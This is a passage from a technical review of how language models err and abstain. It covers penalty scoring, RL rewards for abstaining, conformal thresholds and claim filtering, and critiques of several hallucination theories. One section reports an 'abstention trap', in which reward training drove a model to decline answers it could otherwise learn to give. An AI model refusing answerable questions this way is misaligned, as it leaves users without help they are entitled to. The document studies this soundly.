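In February 2026, they tested whether this would change which methods look good. Four models each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their own two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention a penalty. The shares come from rounded scores, so they can be off by about a percentage point.

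| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| with the check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| with the check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| with the check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| with the check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

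The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants a high accuracy score would leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, each model used its two attempts to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

Without the check, stating a confidence threshold t did not keep the share of wrong answers among those given below 1 − t. All four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%. A score is negative exactly when the share of wrong answers exceeds 1 − t, so more than 25% of the answers given were wrong at the 75% threshold and more than 10% at the 90% threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they were too confident for the scoring rule to control their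 error rate.

### Training with penalties

Reinforcement learning can use the same scores as rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a binary reward, which treats abstaining the same as a wrong answer, with a three-way reward. The three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Training with the binary reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved it. *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in which three-way rewards reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

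The size of the penalty matters less in training than the formula suggests. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and computes for each

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If six of eight sampled answers are wrong and two are abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives an advantage of 1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 9 gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

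*KARL* (2026) reports that early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and all of these push the model towards abstaining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell into an "abstention trap" that prevented it from becoming more accurate. Once every sample in a group is an abstention, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a way to repair collapse when training penalises errors.

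One way to keep a model from abstaining too often is to adapt the reward to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents and first estimates the chance p that the agent answers a training question correctly. Abstaining then earns 1 − p. If p is 80%, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. If p is 10%, abstaining earns 0.9 and answering earns 0.1 on average. Answering therefore earns more on average when p is above 50%, and the gap between the two rewards widens as p moves away from 50%. The method also penalizes the agent for abstaining too often.

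These rewards train the model for a single level of risk. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead wrote the threshold t and the penalty t/(1 − t) into the prompt of each maths problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that this approach failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes another training method for the same purpose.

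A model can also report its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives a reward for this by combining the scores at all thresholds. A model that reports confidence c would answer at every threshold below c, so with a weight w(t) for each threshold it earns

- ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt if the answer is right
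- −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt if it is wrong

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), for example, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest at c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an expected reward of 0.49 if it reports 70% and 0.45 if it reports 90%. The paper proves that exaggerating confidence never raises the expected reward for any such weights.

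That proof concerns the best possible response to the reward, which a trained model may not achieve, especially on topics it did not see in training. A 75% confidence threshold limits errors to 25% of the answers given, but only if the model's confidence is accurate.

### A threshold from labelled answers

Conformal prediction works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because it sets the threshold from examples with known outcomes. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied it to abstention in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). A simple version for whole answers needs 99 questions with checked answers. For a target error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

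1. Give each wrong answer a score equal to the model's confidence in it, and each correct answer a score of zero.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. Answer a new question only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

The method assumes that the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 90th smallest of the other scores only if it is among the top ten, which has a 10% probability. An answer that is both wrong and above the threshold therefore occurs at most 10% of the time. For n examples and a target α, the required rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than nine examples and a 10% target, that rank is greater than n, so the only safe rule is to always abstain.

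Suppose 30 of the 99 answers are wrong. The 69 correct answers have a score of zero, so the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is the 21st lowest confidence among the wrong answers. Nine wrong answers lie above it. If the model often gives high confidence to false answers, the threshold rises until it excludes most of them, which also excludes many correct answers. Better uncertainty scores reduce the number of abstentions, but the guarantee holds with any uncertainty score.

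The 10% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If it answers only 40% of them, up to a quarter of its answers can be wrong. The 10% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. With 99 examples, the true error rate for one set typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1 point.

### Removing claims from longer answers

Refusing to give a whole biography because one date is doubtful also discards its other claims. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to remove individual claims instead. As *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes it, each labelled answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims. The threshold is again the 90th smallest of 99 scores, and the method deletes any claim in a new answer whose confidence is below it.

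| Claim about Ada Lovelace | Confidence | True? | With a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was born in London | 0.95 | yes | kept |
| Was born in 1815 | 0.90 | yes | kept |
| Wrote notes on the Analytical Engine | 0.85 | yes | kept |
| Died in Paris | 0.60 | no | removed |
| Had three children | 0.50 | yes | removed |

If this answer were a labelled example, its score would be 0.60, because any threshold above 0.60 removes its only false claim. The method guarantees that at least 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claims.

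The guarantee holds however the claims within an answer depend on one another, even if one error causes the next or the hazard rises as the model runs out of reliable facts. The method reduces each answer to one score, so only whole answers have to be exchangeable. If errors tend to cluster or come late, they do so in the labelled answers too, and the threshold accounts for this. By contrast, most of the formulas for long answers in earlier sections need some assumption about how errors are related.

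In mathematical reasoning, if the filter deletes the second step of a solution, the third may still be true but no longer follow from anything in the text. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) therefore describes claim-by-claim removal as suitable for biographies but not for reasoning. It presents an alternative that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. This requires a correct map of those dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

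### Averages over prompts

An overall error rate of 10% can hide large differences between topics. If half of the prompts are about famous people and half are about obscure ones, error rates of 2% and 18% still satisfy the 10% guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that these differences arise because the standard method uses the same threshold for every prompt.

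Setting a separate threshold for each topic solves this but requires checking more answers. At 99 answers per topic, 50 topics would require 4,950 checked answers, many with dozens of claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method by Cherian and colleagues (2024) that extends the guarantee to chosen groups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the filter to the prompt, but its guarantee is still an average over all prompts.

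Some papers also offer weaker guarantees. The method in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs* returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is correct. A user who cannot tell which answer is correct gets little protection from the false ones.

### When new answers differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability fails if the prompts, the model or the decoding rule change after the threshold has been set. A change in answer length is enough. Suppose each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false and still passing the filter. An answer of 10 claims then contains a false claim 9.6% of the time, which meets the 10% target, but an answer of 50 claims contains one 39.5% of the time. A threshold set on short biographies can therefore lead to an error rate far above the target on long ones, even if the hazard per claim stays the same.

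The labels can also be wrong. If an automatic checker marks a false claim as supported, the method treats that claim as true when it sets the threshold. The guarantee then limits only the errors the checker would find, so the real error rate may be higher.

### How much text is left

The guarantee does not limit how much the filter deletes, so an empty answer always satisfies it because it contains no false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) says that filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that using a language model to repair them can bring back invented claims. Its method instead changes how the model samples, so that whole answers fall in a high-confidence region.

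Filtering can delete a large share of the true claims. Suppose 10% of claims are false, errors are independent, and the confidence scores of true and false claims follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The table shows what share of the true claims the filter must delete for 90% of answers to be free of errors.

| Claims per answer | False claims to remove | True claims lost, AUROC 0.79 | True claims lost, AUROC 0.90 | True claims lost, AUROC 0.98 |
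|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 95% | 68% | 42% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% | 69% | 28% |

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy on short answers, and the best probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.90 on long ones. With the better detector, an answer of 100 claims would lose more than two thirds of its true content.

Most of this loss comes from requiring an answer with no errors. With an AUROC of 0.90, halving the average share of false claims from 10% to 5% would lose only about 5% of the true claims, whatever the answer's length. For a long report, limiting the share of false claims may be more useful than guaranteeing that there are none, unless a single error would do serious harm.

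### How often current models err and abstain

The company Artificial Analysis measures both errors and abstentions with a test of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, such as law and health. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It reports three numbers:

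- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** rewards correct answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

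The third number, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread because it is 100% for a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly and about 9% only partially or not at all, which makes its hallucination rate 12/21, or about 57%. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version drops the questions that had become too easy, so progress has been larger than the difference between the two scores.

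Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it was wrong on fewer than 4% of all questions. It achieved this partly by answering less. Its net score is at most 64, because it is not among the top three. With a 4% hallucination rate, that puts its accuracy at no more than about 65%, and it left at least a third of the questions without a full answer. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains often enough.

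Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if its accuracy is above about 49%. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29, less than a model that never answers. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. This combination can lower a model's overall score when it answers more questions correctly. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its accuracy would rise to 80% and add 0.10 points to its overall score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, because fewer responses would count as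 not correct, and this would subtract 0.14 points. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since a correct answer always raises it.

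## Do the unified mathematical frameworks hold up?

A conformal threshold guarantees an average error rate but doesn't explain why errors occur. Four recent papers attempt broader theories that connect the causes of errors with ways to detect or reduce them. All four build on correct standard results, but their new claims depend on further steps, several of which fail on examples small enough to check by hand.

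### Kiprono's framework

Kiprono reports no experiments, so the framework depends entirely on its formulas. Many are standard and sound, including those for KL divergence, calibration error, averaging over dropout passes, and kernel language entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The formula for retrieval, which adds documents r from a search to the context, is also correct:

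P(next token) = Σᵣ P(next token | r) · P(r)

Suppose one document has a weight of 80% and makes "London" 95% likely, and a second has a weight of 20% and makes it 50% likely. The combined probability of "London" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86%. To merge the results of several searches, Kiprono scores each document by adding up 1/(k + rank) across the searches. With k = 60, a document that comes fifth in two searches scores 0.031 and beats one that comes first and fiftieth, which scores 0.025.

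The framework adds a formula for growing errors and several terms based on a token's position. The first assumes that the model underestimates the probability Pₜ of each correct token by εₜ, and gives the resulting "deviation" in the probability of the whole text as

ΔP ≈ (P₁ − ε₁) · (P₂ − ε₂) · … · (Pₙ − εₙ)

For three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the formula gives a deviation of 0.89³ = 0.705. But that is the probability of the text after the errors, and the actual deviation is 0.9³ − 0.89³ = 0.024. With no errors, the deviation should be zero, but the formula would give 0.9³ = 0.729.

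The corrected formula still doesn't show that later tokens become more likely to be false. It compares two probabilities of the same fixed text and doesn't make a later ε depend on an earlier mistake.

### The phase terms

The original transformer marks each token's position with sines and cosines of many frequencies. Kiprono calls the angle inside them the phase φₜ and proposes that uncertainty rises and falls with it:

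phase-aware variance = (base variance) · (1 + γ sin² φₜ)

But a token has many phases, one for each frequency in its position encoding, and the paper doesn't specify which one to use as φ. A model with 512 position numbers per token uses 256 frequencies, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to about 60,000. At token 100, the phase is 100 radians for the highest frequency and 0.01 for the lowest. With γ = 1, the variance grows by 26% if φ is the phase for the highest frequency and by 0.01% if it is the phase for the lowest.

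Kiprono also states that modern language models use these sinusoidal embeddings, but Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use rotary embeddings. These rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. Moving two tokens 1,000 places further along rotates both vectors equally, so the angle between them stays the same. Attention therefore depends directly on the distance between tokens, not on an absolute phase.

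A second variance formula includes a term β tan² φₜ, which has no upper limit. If φ is the fastest angle and β = 0.1, this term multiplies the variance by 1.04 at token 10 and by about 5,100 at token 11, because 11 radians is close to an angle where the tangent is infinite. A base variance of 0.01 becomes 51, although the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. Kiprono's proposed system intervenes when this variance is high, so it would flag the eleventh token of every answer.

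In contrastive decoding, the framework adds η sin φₜ to each candidate token's score. All candidates for a position share the same phase, so they all receive the same bonus. The three tokens in the earlier example scored −0.18, 0.69 and −0.69. A bonus of 0.5 changes the scores to 0.32, 1.19 and −0.19, but greedy decoding still picks the second token, and the sampling probabilities are still 25%, 60% and 15%. The bonus could matter only in a search that compares texts of different lengths, where it would favour some lengths regardless of whether the text is true.

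The phase also cancels in a modified version of kernel language entropy. Take the earlier matrix for two answers with a similarity of 0.5, and give the answers phases φ₁ and φ₂ with a difference of θ. The modified matrix is

[ 0.50 0.25e^(iθ) ]
[ 0.25e^(−iθ) 0.50 ]

Its eigenvalues λ solve (0.50 − λ)² = 0.25e^(iθ) · 0.25e^(−iθ) = 0.0625. They are 0.75 and 0.25 for every θ, so the entropy remains 0.56 nats. The same cancellation occurs for any number of answers, because multiplying a matrix by W on one side and W⁻¹ on the other doesn't change its eigenvalues.

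An appendix replaces ordinary probabilities with complex ones, which have a phase of their own:

p(y) = e^(u_y + i·v_y) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ + i·vⱼ)

For two tokens with u = 0 and phases of 0 and π, the denominator is 1 + (−1) = 0, so the formula is undefined. With phases of 0 and π/2, each token has a magnitude of 0.71, so the magnitudes add up to 1.41. The paper gives 0.5 for each because its magnitude formula leaves out the phases in the denominator.

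Kiprono acknowledges that the phase-based uncertainty needs empirical validation and proposes studying whether phase is related to hallucination risk. The fastest sin² term repeats about every three tokens, so hallucinations would have to rise and fall on that cycle, whatever the text is about.

### A valid bound can be uninformative

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* takes a safer route by applying a known result from learning theory. It counts each answer as 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and bounds the average rate on new prompts:

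true rate ≤ measured rate + √[(KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Here P is a distribution over possible models chosen before training, Q is the distribution after training, n is the number of labelled answers and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If 5% of 10,000 answers contain hallucinations, δ is 1% and the divergence is 100 nats, the true rate is at most about 12%.

For a single trained model, the divergence is the information needed to pick it out from all possible models. With 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, and no prior preference among their settings, that is about 78 billion nats, which puts the bound far above 100%. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* calls the result "mostly conceptual". A conformal threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on model size.

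### HalluGuard's two kinds of risk

*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further than either paper by deriving a detector from a bound and testing it. It appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

They represent the meaning of each answer as a point in space. Let u\* be the correct answer, u the answer that the model writes, and ū the average of all the answers it might write. The distance from the truth then splits into two parts:

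‖u\* − u‖ ≤ ‖u\* − ū‖ + ‖ū − u‖

This is the triangle inequality, so it always holds. If "London" is at 0, "Paris" is at 1 and the model writes "Paris" 20% of the time, then ū = 0.2. When it writes "Paris", its distance from the correct answer, "London", is 1, of which 0.2 is systematic error and 0.8 is random scatter.

Zeng and colleagues call the first part data-driven and the second reasoning-driven, but the inequality doesn't justify these names. If a model hasn't learned a person's birthday and gives a different date each time, its scatter is large even though the cause is missing knowledge. If a model always miscounts the letters of a word in the same way, its error is entirely systematic, even though it may be able to spell the word.

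### What the bound assumes

The theorem lists three assumptions: the average answer exists, similar texts have similar positions, and the average responds smoothly to small changes in the model's internal state. The proof also needs an unlisted assumption about the systematic part.

Its bound for that part is a constant multiplied by the distance from u\* to the nearest point in a space U. Zeng and colleagues first define U to contain u\*, so the distance is zero. This would mean that every model is right on average, but a model that always writes "Paris" is not.

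Later, U is the smaller set of meanings that the model can reach. The distance can then be positive, but the proof assumes that the model's average answer is the projection of the correct answer onto U, which is roughly the best approximation available. A model that can write "London" but always writes "Paris" violates this assumption too. The theorem therefore does not apply to the systematic factual errors it is supposed to measure.

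For the scatter, the bound is

‖ū − u‖ ≤ K · e^(−Kε²/C) · α · (e^(βT) − 1)

T is the length of the answer, K is the number of answers sampled, β is the growth rate of small disturbances, and the other symbols are constants. The bound on the right side shrinks towards zero as K grows. Suppose ε²/C = 0.1 and the part after the first exponential equals 1. The bound is then 3.7 for ten samples and 0.005 for a hundred. But if a model writes "London" and "Paris" equally often, sampling more answers makes their average more stable while each answer stays 0.5 away from it.

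The length-dependent part correctly calculates that if each step multiplies a small disturbance by at most σ, then T steps multiply it by at most σᵀ. For 100 steps, that limit is about 130 if σ = 1.05 and 0.006 if σ = 0.95. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning-driven hallucinations grow exponentially with length, but an upper limit on their growth cannot show that they do.

Their test of the bound doesn't add evidence either. They created the risk curves by adding random noise to the bound's own two components, then compared the curves with the bound. The curves and the bound had the same exponential shape because both came from the same formula.

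### From the bound to the detector

The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares inputs by how the network's output for each would change with its parameters. The working detector uses the model's hidden states instead:

1. The model writes ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5.
2. The detector takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer, from the middle layer, and cuts off extreme values.
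3. It passes the hidden states through small trained layers and builds a matrix M from them.
4. It computes a score from the matrix:

score = det(M) + ln σ − ln κ²

Here det(M) is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and σ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a disturbance. Zeng and colleagues say that computing the step-by-step factors directly is intractable for models with billions of parameters, and they don't explain how they estimate σ for such models when they describe their implementation.

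For two answers with similarity s, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 + s and 1 − s. The table leaves out σ and shows that the rest of the score falls as the answers become more alike.

| Similarity s | det(M) | κ | det(M) − ln κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | −1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 19 | −5.70 |

Like semantic entropy, this part of the score therefore measures disagreement between samples and misses falsehoods that a model repeats in every sample.

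The signs in the score don't follow from the theory. According to the derivation, a large σ and a large κ both increase the risk, but the score gives one a plus sign and the other a minus sign. The main text derives a bound on systematic error that falls as det(M) rises, while a theorem in the appendix gives a bound that rises with det(M). Neither version produces the printed score. The detector may still work, but its accuracy would be an experimental finding rather than a consequence of the bound.

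### HalluGuard's results

Zeng and colleagues compared the detector with 11 others on ten benchmarks and nine models, and report that it performed best overall. They labelled answers as false in two ways, by ROUGE overlap with a reference and by using a language model as judge. The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth. EigenScore, the earlier measure of spread in hidden states, came second in every case; their paper calls it Inside.

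| Model | HalluGuard, ROUGE | EigenScore, ROUGE | HalluGuard, judge | EigenScore, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.624 | 0.620 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.801 | 0.795 | 0.710 | 0.661 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.649 | 0.646 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.661 |

HalluGuard's scores are 0.09 to 0.17 lower when the judge labels the answers than when ROUGE does, and for two of the four models its lead nearly disappears. The judge's labels are probably more reliable, since ROUGE often marks long correct answers as false.

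Much of the signal may come from the text itself. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the hidden states with text embeddings from BERT, a small separate model, the ROUGE-based AUROC fell only to 0.814 for QwQ-32B and 0.790 for Mistral-7B, both still above EigenScore's scores. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that on HaluEval, another of the ten benchmarks, a detector that used only text embeddings beat a probe of hidden states. A high score on that benchmark therefore need not reflect anything inside the model.

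Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For GPT-2 on RAGTruth, one table in the appendix gives HalluGuard an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.22, and the next table gives 81.22. For three of the five models in these tables, the TruthfulQA figures in the first table reappear to two decimals under HaluEval in the second. The paper also reports results for GPT-2 and other text-only models on POPE, which asks questions about images, without explaining how the models received the images. Someone would need to repeat these experiments before relying on small differences between detectors.

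Zeng and colleagues also used the score to guide a search over partial answers. With this search, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 81.0% of a set of maths problems, compared with 72.7% with ordinary prompting. When a simpler score based on the model's raw outputs guided the search, the model solved 78.0%, so over half of the gain was possible without the new theory.

### The reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks how much of the answer the prompt determines. Let X be the prompt and Y the reference answer. The reliability ceiling is

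R\* = I(X; Y) / H(Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the prompt, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a set of questions about birthplaces has four equally common answers, so H(Y) is 2 bits. If each prompt contains only a first name shared by two people born in different cities, H(Y | X) is 1 bit and the ceiling is 50%.

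Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed this ceiling. The proof is short and sound. The model receives only the prompt, so its output cannot contain more information about the reference answer than the prompt does.

But this kind of reliability measures how much information an answer gives about the correct one, not whether the answer is correct. If every prompt identifies one person, a model that always swaps London with Paris and Rome with Berlin gets every answer wrong but has a reliability of 100%, because anyone who knew the rule could recover the correct city. If either of two drugs is a good answer and the reference names one at random, the ceiling falls, even though a model that always names the first drug never makes an error.

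The ceiling also doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A question about Ada Lovelace's birthday has one correct answer, so no uncertainty remains once the question is clear, and the ceiling is 100% even for a model whose training data didn't include the date.

A second theorem connects the ceiling to the chance that an answer of L tokens fails to match the reference closely enough:

chance of failure ≥ [H(Y) − log₂(2N)] / (L · log₂ V) − R\*

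V is the size of the vocabulary and N is the largest number of reference answers that one output can match. For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, 300 bits of uncertainty, N = 1 and a ceiling of 10%, the chance of failure is at least 9%. With a ceiling of 20%, the bound is negative, so it places no limit on the chance of failure.

Majumdar compared benchmark scores rather than measuring R\* directly. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models score about the same and well below the maximum, whereas on maths benchmarks they score about the same only when their scores are nearly perfect. This fits a lower ceiling for subjective tasks, but inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern.

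### How added context raises the ceiling

Majumdar divides the gap below 100% into two parts:

1 − R\* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The first part, δᵣ, comes from missing information that someone could supply, and the second, δᵤ, from matters of taste that have no fixed answer. In the birthplace example, adding the surname removes the remaining bit of uncertainty and raises the ceiling from 50% to 100%. Majumdar proves that added context never lowers the ceiling and raises it by at most δᵣ, provided the context gives information only about the first part.

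This result explains why retrieval can help, but it describes the best possible use of the context. A false document cannot lower the ceiling, because an ideal model could ignore it. Real models, though, often repeat the false names in such documents, as the tests with swapped answers showed.

### When later tokens cannot undo an error

Majumdar studies long answers by measuring the distance between the model's text and the reference as both grow. An answer succeeds if the final distance is within a tolerance. One assumption is that extending the two texts never reduces the distance, so later tokens never undo an error.

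Like LeCun's argument, this assumption suits a biography in which every claim must be true, but not a chain of thought in which only the final result counts. It can fail even for the number of failed tests, the distance Majumdar suggests for code. If a program sets a value to 5 instead of 3 and a later line changes it to 3, the unfinished program fails tests that the finished one passes.

With this assumption, the theory gives LeCun's exponential again. If every token has at least a chance ε of exceeding the tolerance on its own, the chance of success over L tokens is at most e^(−εL). For ε = 1% and 100 tokens, this bound is 36.8%, almost the same as 0.99¹⁰⁰.

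Majumdar then adds a factor for errors that make later ones more likely:

chance of success ≤ γ · e^(−εL), where γ = √(average of e^(−G))

G is the extra risk from earlier errors, added up over all steps. The proof supports only a factor of e^(−εL/2), and the stronger printed version, with e^(−εL), is false. Suppose any wrong token makes the answer fail, and each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of success after 100 tokens is then 36.6%. Under Majumdar's definition, every step after a failure adds 0.99 to G, which makes γ about 0.61. The printed version therefore puts the upper limit on the chance of success at 0.61 × 0.368 = 22%, below the actual rate. The version in the proof puts it at 0.61 × 0.607 = 37%, just above the actual rate.

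No error causes another in this example, yet γ is well below 1. The factor therefore doesn't isolate error propagation.

### The dependency kernel

Majumdar uses the dependency kernel to predict which tasks let errors spread. For positions s and t, it is

K(s, t) = I(yₛ; yₜ | all other tokens, X)

This is the information that one token of the reference gives about another when everything else is known. A banded kernel links only nearby tokens, which Majumdar considers typical of code, while a dense kernel also links distant ones, such as rhymes in a poem.

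The next result assumes that the extra risk at each step is proportional to the step's links with earlier wrong tokens. It then gives

- γ ≥ e^(−c₁L) for a banded kernel
- γ ≤ 2e^(−c₂L) for a dense kernel

Majumdar's results don't establish the paper's conclusion that code is more robust to early errors than poetry. They give a lower limit on γ for code and an upper limit for poetry, and both allow exponential decay. With c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = 0.01 and 100 tokens, γ could be as low as 10⁻¹³ for code and as high as 0.74 for poetry. The extra risk is at most 1 per step, so γ is at least e^(−L/2) for any task, even without a banded kernel.

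The assumption behind the kernel also conflicts with experiments. If a task has exactly one correct output, the prompt determines every token, so no token adds information about another and the kernel is zero everywhere. Errors should then not spread. Yet in the DNA task, wrong letters earlier in the output made later letters less accurate, and in Serval's counting task, a planted error persisted in all 20 runs. How errors spread depends on how the model uses its own output, but the kernel describes only how the tokens of a correct text depend on one another.

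Majumdar measured only the texts in five datasets, and found stronger links between nearby tokens in code and maths, and weaker, more widespread links in news and stories. The quantity measured was the information shared between two positions, ignoring the prompt and the other tokens, which is simpler than the kernel. Majumdar didn't test whether errors spread.

### What the verifier result proves

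Majumdar also considers a perfect verifier that inspects the text during generation and replaces any faulty part with a correct one. The theorem shows that this cannot lower γ. But γ appears in an upper limit on success, so raising it only loosens the limit and doesn't prove that more answers succeed.

The limit no longer applies, because its proof requires that errors are never undone, and the verifier is there to undo them. Suppose each token again has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the verifier corrects every error before the next token. Only an error in the last token can then survive, so 99% of answers succeed. The formula would give a limit of 61%, even with γ at its maximum of 1.

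The two-state chain from LeCun's case handles repair more simply because it has an explicit recovery rate. Majumdar argues that real verifiers help more with code than with poetry, because a program can check syntax and types in unfinished code, while the quality of a line of verse may depend on lines not yet written. This is plausible, but it follows from the nature of the two tasks, not from the theorem.
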